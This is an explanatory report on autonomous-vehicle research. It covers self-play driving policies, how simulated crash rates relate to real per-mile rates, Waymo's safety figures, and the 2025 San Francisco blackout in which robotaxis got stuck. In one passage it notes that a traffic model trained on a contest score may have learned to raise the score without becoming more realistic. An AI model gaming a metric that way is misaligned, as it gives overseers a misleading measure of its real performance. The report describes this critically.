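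Wang, Rahmani and colleagues tested more capable drivers in 2026. They paired drivers from their five training runs in all 25 combinations, at many stages of training and for three pairs of cities. The success rate with partners from other runs was never more than half a percentage point below the rate with copies from the same run. At one stage of training in Singapore, both rates were 94.3%.

This is good evidence that the five runs produced drivers with shared habits. The researchers think this happened because all five began by imitating human drivers, and a penalty during self-play kept them close to that starting point. The result therefore doesn't show that networks trained from scratch would drive together equally well, or that these drivers could cope with ones trained by another method. When the researchers put a single car among recordings of real traffic, its success rate fell.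 They suggest that it had learned to merge and yield in ways that rely on the other driver to respond, which a recording can't do.

### Self-play on a very large scale

One possible remedy is to train a network among copies of itself that behave very differently from one another. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this at Apple with a simulator called Gigaflow. One network controlled every car, lorry, bicycle and pedestrian, up to 150 per scene. These simulated road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

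Each agent had its own randomly chosen settings for how much weight it gave to things such as red lights, collisions and staying in its lane. As a result, some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights and a few would drive against the traffic. Each agent could see only its own settings, so it had to drive among others whose style it didn't know. In a test where three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, the agents learned right turns first and made unprotected left turns reliably only late in training.

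The best-known result is an average of 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. This is a self-play score, meaning that the same network drove every vehicle. For this test, the researchers set all the vehicles to prioritise safety, reduced the random disturbances and let the vehicles make decisions more often than in training. For reference, the paper gives a United States figure of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but those people share the road with unfamiliar drivers. The 17.5-year result shows that the simulator can run realistic traffic for a long time without accidents, which was the purpose of the test.

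The network also drove among other kinds of drivers, and these results are more direct evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes (1.3%) on the nuPlan benchmark and 187 in 44,097 (0.4%) on Waymax. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and judged that only five of the 187 on Waymax were both avoidable and their car's fault. This was their own judgement, though they published videos of every case. Formulas controlled the other cars in these tests, although the researchers describe them as recorded human drivers. On Waymax, the other cars followed the paths of real drivers, but a formula set their speeds, so the car under test never had to respond to human behaviour when settling who crossed first.

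Later papers question how varied Gigaflow's training traffic was and whether its driving habits suit people. *SHRED* (2026) and *TerraZero* (2026) both point out that all of Gigaflow's agents used the same vehicle dynamics model, and *SHRED* adds that the variety came mainly from the settings of a single shared network. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that only maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and be unable to coordinate safely with people.

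Sisask and colleagues found such a habit when they tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with smaller networks. They built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The side road had a yield line. There were no crashes, so the policy had a perfect safety record by the usual count, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the crossing order changed in just one scene. The cars were settling who goes first with almost no regard for the rule a human driver would expect them to follow.

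The training records also show that a careful car's safety depends on other cars. About 19% of pairs included at least one car that gave very little weight to avoiding collisions, but such cars were involved in 49% of the collisions. How much weight the other car in the pair gave to avoiding collisions made little difference.

The most direct comparison comes from Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained cars by self-play with a reward only for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. They then tested them in 10,000 new scenes from real traffic, first among copies and then among recordings of the original drivers. In another version, they first trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving and added a penalty during self-play for departing from it:

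penalty ∝ Σ P_human × ln(P_human / P_car),

where P_human and P_car are the probabilities that the imitating network and the car give to each action. Suppose the imitating network would brake with a probability of 80% and go with 20%. The sum is 0.19 for a car that is equally likely to do either, and 1.91 for one that goes 95% of the time. The car can still learn a better action than a person would choose, but the reward has to justify it.

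| Training | Crashes among copies | Crashes among recorded drivers | Of these, the car's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play with 3 hours of human driving | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Imitation only, 52 days of human driving | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

The crash rate of the cars trained only by self-play nearly tripled when they drove among recorded human drivers instead of other self-play cars. Unfamiliar driving habits explain only part of the increase, because recorded drivers also can't brake to avoid a crash. The first two rows give a fairer comparison, since both kinds of car faced the same recordings. Adding half an hour of human driving data to the training cut the at-fault crash rate by two-thirds, though this may be partly because it made the cars slower and more patient. Cars trained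 with human data took 64 time steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 for those trained without it. Their crashes were also milder, with 2% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 23% for self-play alone.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tried the reverse. Cars trained only among recordings had an at-fault rate of 0.2% to 0.3% there, but 0.8% to 1.2% among copies of themselves. They had never trained with drivers that responded to them. Both kinds of training produced cars that looked safest with the kind of partner they had trained with.

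## What the results say about real roads

A 1% crash rate is a good score in a simulator, but a driver who made five contested left turns a day at that rate would crash about every 20 days, which would be unacceptable on real roads. The hybrid planner that did best in Rahmani and colleagues' highway-env comparison crashed in 5.2% of left turns even in light traffic.

These rates look much worse than human driving mainly because researchers choose hard scenes. In highway-env, the program starts a challenger vehicle at roughly the agent's distance from the junction, so the two are likely to meet. On an ordinary drive, many junctions are clear when the car arrives, or the other driver is so far away that it's obvious who should go first. A crash rate per episode leaves out those easy crossings, so it doesn't measure how far a car would drive between crashes.

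### From episodes to miles

Converting one rate into the other takes a second number:

crashes per mile = crash chance per conflict × conflicts per mile.

A conflict here means any encounter of the kind the simulator stages, whether or not it becomes dangerous. If a car has a 1% chance of crashing in each conflict, it crashes about once in 20,000 miles when it meets a conflict every 200 miles, and about once in 2,000 miles when it meets one every 20 miles. To get a complete crash rate, a researcher would have to repeat this calculation for every kind of conflict, including merges and lane changes, and add up the rates.

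A simulator can estimate the chance of a crash per conflict, but the number of conflicts per mile has to come from real roads, because the researcher decides how often cars meet in the simulation.

The recordings from which Wang and colleagues extracted their left turns give one estimate of how often these encounters happen. In 2009 and 2010, 108 people drove 16 sensor-equipped cars for 213,309 miles, mostly around Detroit. On 1,055 occasions, or once every 202 miles, one of these cars was going straight through a junction when an oncoming vehicle turned left across its path. Each encounter has one vehicle turning and one going straight, so across all traffic, drivers should be in either position about equally often.

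The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Ten lorries in the same project recorded 5,780 such encounters in 601,994 miles, or one every 104 miles, though they took different routes and had different radar. The researchers also left out encounters that were very short or that the radar tracked poorly. Location presumably matters too, since a car in central San Francisco would meet more turning traffic than one in suburban Detroit. Any error in the estimate carries directly into the crash rate per mile, however good the simulation is.

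The encounter frequency and the crash rate also have to describe the same kind of encounter. Most of the 1,055 encounters were routine, with plenty of room between the vehicles. Multiplying their frequency by a crash rate from deliberately difficult scenes would greatly overestimate the number of crashes.

Very good scores per episode can still mean frequent crashes. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated road users and tested them in 10,000 new scenes based on real traffic. On average, 99.8% of the vehicles in a scene reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The researchers estimate that their vehicles crash about every 10 kilometres. A scene lasts nine seconds, so a car averaging 10 metres a second covers 90 metres. If 0.75% of cars collide or leave the road in that distance, there is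 one incident every 12 kilometres.

The study cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States as a whole, and one per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. Even the San Francisco figure is about 2,500 times the distance between crashes in the simulation. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the simulator counts every touch, while many minor collisions on real roads are never reported to police. But under-reporting alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

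### How many crash-free miles are enough

The upper limit for crash-free episodes has a counterpart for distance. If a car's true rate is r crashes per mile and crashes happen independently, its chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). Setting that chance at 5% gives

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

A company therefore needs about 3/r crash-free miles to show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below r per mile. That is 3 million miles for an event that happens once in a million miles, and 300 million for one that happens once in 100 million. If one such event happens along the way, the required distance rises to about 4.7/r.

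Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes figures for five areas that illustrate the rule. By June 2026, its cars had driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles and 8.6 million in the Atlanta area, with no crash in either place that the company classes as causing serious injury or death. Its table shows a 100% reduction in such crashes for both areas, compared with human drivers.

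The evidence is much stronger for Los Angeles than for Atlanta. Under the 3/r rule, the upper limit on the rate in Los Angeles is 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, the upper limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the true rate could still be higher than the human one. Drivers with the human rate would have about a 15% chance of covering 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash.

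The rule also assumes the rate r stays the same. If the company changes the software or sends the cars to new roads, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the current rate. A researcher also cannot replace the missing road miles with simulated ones unless she knows how closely the simulated conflicts resemble real ones.

### What the simulator leaves out

Most of the simulators in these studies give the agent exact positions and speeds, but a real car has to estimate them. Suppose a turning car will clear the conflict zone in 3.75 seconds, and it estimates that an oncoming car 60 metres from the zone is travelling at 12 metres a second. At that speed, the oncoming car would arrive after 5 seconds, leaving a margin of 1.25 seconds. If the estimate is a fifth too low and the true speed is 15 metres a second, the oncoming car arrives after 4 seconds and the margin is only 0.25 seconds.

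Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues removed part of this gap by giving each vehicle information only about the area within 50 metres of it. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, so an agent that needs five seconds to turn could set off in front of a car it couldn't yet see. Within the 50 metres, though, the data were exact. To measure how much exact data helps, researchers could run one policy through the same scenes twice, once with the simulator's positions and once with positions estimated from simulated sensors.

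Simple models of vehicle motion leave out loss of grip. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour stops in 24 metres if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but needs 48 metres on a slippery road that allows only half as much braking. A policy trained on roads with constant grip may start to brake too late on a slippery one.

Wang and colleagues compared left turns in summer and winter and found no detectable difference in speeds or margins, for either cars or lorries. They suggest that road crews had cleared the snow promptly or that people had avoided driving in the worst weather. Season may matter little for most turns around Detroit, but the recordings can't show what drivers do on ice.

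Many of the test scenes also have no pedestrians or cyclists. According to Waymo's human benchmark, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the distance its taxis have driven, and 158 of those would have involved a pedestrian or cyclist. A simulator that contains only cars can't produce crashes with pedestrians or cyclists. It also leaves out a common complication of left turns, in which the driver finds a gap in the oncoming traffic but then has to stop for someone on the crosswalk, with the back of the car still in the oncoming lane.

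### Simulated drivers and real ones

For coordination, the most important difference between simulation and real roads is how other drivers react. Cars replayed from recordings don't react at all, and cars that follow a fixed formula lack the variety of human behaviour (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025, *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*). Newer simulators use neural networks that learn from recordings and then generate each road user's movements step by step.

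A public contest, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, measures how realistically such networks simulate traffic. Each entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, for up to 128 road users. The scoring program then uses those 32 versions to estimate how probable the real continuation was. The score combines measures of how the vehicles move, how they interact and whether they keep to the road.

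Pei and colleagues' model scored 0.7858, the highest on the leaderboard when they submitted it. This doesn't mean that its traffic was 79% realistic, because even a perfect simulator should score below 1. People in the same situation do different things, so such a simulator would be unlikely to make every recorded detail highly probable. The researchers also used the contest's score as a reward during part of the training. That probably improved the traffic, but the model may also have learned to raise its score in ways that don't make the traffic more humanlike.

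According to Cornelisse and colleagues, about 4% of simulated road users in the best entries to the 2024 contest collided and 1% to 2% left the road, while the recorded people rarely or never did either. With ten simulated cars per scene, a 4% rate means about one two-car collision in every five scenes. An engineer testing whether her car crashes in 1% of left turns would have to separate its mistakes from a much larger number caused by the background traffic.

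The self-play vehicles trained by Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues collide far less often, but that doesn't mean they drive like humans either. They were rewarded only for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They could do all three while crossing in an order that no human driver would expect, as Sisask and colleagues' cars did at the yield line.

Such differences probably explain part of the rise in crashes when Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues moved their self-play cars from driving among copies of themselves to driving among recorded human drivers. A test with real people would show how much of the rise they explain, but it would be dangerous at normal speeds.

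### What simulation does well

Simulation lets researchers repeat conflicts that are rare on the road as often as they like, without risking injury. Rahmani and colleagues ran 9,000 left turns in their comparison. At one encounter every 202 miles, a car would have to drive about 1.8 million miles to have that many encounters with oncoming vehicles, and most would be easy.

Researchers can also test different methods in identical simulated scenes, with the same starting positions, whereas on a road one car might meet heavier traffic or more patient drivers than another. The comparison then depends much less on the unknown number of conflicts per mile. If two methods would meet the same conflicts on the road, that number multiplies both crash rates equally, so a method that halves the crash rate per conflict also halves it per mile. This holds only if the simulated scenes have a realistic mix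 of difficulty and neither method avoids conflicts that the other would enter, for example by choosing a different route.

Engineers at Waymo first used simulation to find out what a test car would have done if its safety driver hadn't taken control, which road tests can't show. James Stout, who led the simulation team, told Popular Science that they continued the scene in the simulator. They also use simulation to check that a software update hasn't made the car worse at something it could already do. When the article appeared several years ago, the company was simulating 10 million miles a day.

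Simulation is better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. If a car crashes in a scene that could happen on a real road and that another policy gets through, engineers have found something to fix, even if the success rate is hard to interpret and they don't know how often the scene occurs. A thousand successes are weaker evidence, because the tests may not have included the dangerous scene.

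### Crashes at real junctions

About 44% of US crashes happen at intersections, according to a figure that Wang and colleagues cite. Just over a quarter of fatal crashes happen there, so intersection crashes are less deadly than average. Wang and colleagues also report that NHTSA ranks the left turn across oncoming traffic second among ten types of conflict that messages between cars might help to prevent.

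Waymo's taxis provide the largest public record of driverless cars at intersections. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. By June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million miles, and the reduction was still 96%. The table shows Waymo's figures for crashes in which anyone was injured, regardless of fault.

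| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All types, including others | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

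Chance can't explain the intersection result, because with 15 recorded crashes, the 95% range for the underlying number extends to about 25, which would still be a 94% reduction. Rear-end crashes fell much less and make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth for human drivers. This fits the suspicion that other drivers run into cautious self-driving cars. But rear-end crashes were still only about half as frequent per mile as among human drivers, so any extra ones caused by caution did not outweigh the reductions.

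The intersection figure covers more than unprotected left turns. It includes junctions with and without traffic lights, and cases where both cars were going straight on crossing roads. It also measures a whole taxi service, in which remote staff can advise a car and managers can suspend operations, whereas a policy in a left-turn simulation has no such support.

Even so, real standards are demanding. Suppose, very roughly, that all the intersection crashes came from encounters like those recorded around Detroit, which happened once every 202 miles. Human drivers would then have an injury crash in about one encounter in 3,300, and Waymo's cars in about one in 90,000. By the 3/r rule, applied to encounters instead of miles, a researcher would need about 10,000 episodes without an injury crash to show that a policy beat the human rate, and about 270,000 to show that it beat Waymo's. The episodes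 would also have to be as easy, on average, as ordinary driving. Most of the left-turn studies ran between 20 and a few thousand episodes per method.

### How fair the human benchmark is

The expected numbers come from police reports and estimates of distance driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate.

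That last adjustment is uncertain because it uses a national estimate, and reporting varies from place to place. Without it, the expected number of intersection crashes would fall from 404 to about 275, and Waymo's 15 would still be about 95% fewer.

Location has a larger effect on the reported reduction in crashes. The human benchmark for all injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. The company therefore reports a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), although its cars had slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco. If the San Francisco benchmark is too high, the reported reduction for that city is overstated.

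Crash rates also have to count the same unit to be comparable. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out at 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it compares its rate with the rate for crashed vehicles. Using the rate for crashes instead would almost double the taxis' apparent risk relative to other vehicles. Simulator studies that mix rates per episode with rates per vehicle have the same problem.

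Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison with human drivers is possible with current data. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the company has no suitable data on when human drivers cover their miles, so it can't adjust for the time of day. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is reasonable for comparing the taxis with existing traffic, but this benchmark can't show whether they drive better than an alert, sober person.

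Waymo did the analysis itself, although it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculations. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, notes that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found problems the injury figures don't cover, including close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services.

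A good record on city streets doesn't necessarily carry over to other roads. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 96% figure is irrelevant to that decision.

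None of these crash rates includes taxis that stop and block a junction without touching anything.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out at many intersections, leaving them effectively unsignalised. Fortune (2025) reported that videos showed some Waymo taxis stopping at the dark lights with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle of the intersection and drivers had to swerve around them.

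When a car's software was uncertain whether to cross, it sent a confirmation request to remote workers. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), these workers don't take over the controls but send advice that the car normally follows. The car waits until it receives their answer.

Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that the first lights failed at around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual and replies slowed down. The company suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most areas.

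A modest overload can cause long delays. In a hypothetical case where 12 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 10 of them, a queue of 60 cars builds up in half an hour, and the next car to ask will wait six minutes. Even if requests then fall to nine a minute, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog. Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make such delays worse. He also pointed out that where robotaxis block one another, staff may have to free them in a particular order. This is the same problem as finding which of several waiting cars has to move first, and it is difficult if the system handles every car as a separate case.

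Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a stoppage, a car that can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve it in the rest, at most 63 cases.

These numbers don't give a stuck rate for dark junctions, because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion or a stationary vehicle ahead. Waymo adds that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 dark lights that the company says its cars crossed successfully would also be misleading, because a car that waited ten minutes and then crossed could be counted in both figures.

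The effect on emergency services is also uncertain. A Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its later filing, the company said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, but it didn't estimate how many emergency vehicles had been delayed.

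A left-turn simulation probably wouldn't have predicted this failure. The cars had crossed individual dark junctions thousands of times, but they got stuck in the power cut because hundreds of them depended on the same remote staff, who fell behind. A test with four cars doesn't reproduce that shared dependence. The conversion from conflicts to miles also assumes that one car's failure doesn't make another's more likely, which wasn't true during the power cut.

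### What regulators required

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the outage renewed calls for stricter regulation. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the taxi service. The commission sent Waymo written questions in January 2026. Waymo answered that it had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to tell the cars which area had lost power so that they would request confirmation less often. It said the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address.

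On 28 April, the DMV adopted rules that it had been drafting since before the power cut. Under these rules, described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet or where it operates. Some of the rules take effect in stages. An order to leave may not help much if the cars in the area are already stuck.

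The California DMV's new rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also require a company applying for its first permit to run a public service to report every "vehicle immobilization" from the previous 12 months. A January draft from the California DMV (2026) defines this as a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or a human has to drive it. By that definition, the power cut probably produced no more than 63 cases, because the other cars drove on by themselves. The commission's two-minute definition gives 1,593, at least 25 times as many. Two regulators in the same state could therefore publish very different but correct figures for the same evening.

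The commission returned to the subject when Waymo asked to expand its service. San Diego's public transport agency objected that stopped taxis could block its buses and trams, citing the San Francisco power cut. Commission staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road. But they did ask Waymo in May how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and approved the expansion on 14 August, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

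Dozens of Waymo cars blocked San Francisco streets again when they got stranded in heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies. His letter cited reports that the manual controls meant for public safety workers had not worked as designed, and he wanted a working override and proof that the cars could cope with large incidents (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

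The left-turn tests don't include floods, flat batteries or overloaded remote staff, so a low stuck rate in them isn't evidence that a fleet will keep moving in an emergency. The tests more closely resemble a traffic jam that ABC7 San Francisco attributed to a "standoff" between three Waymo cars.
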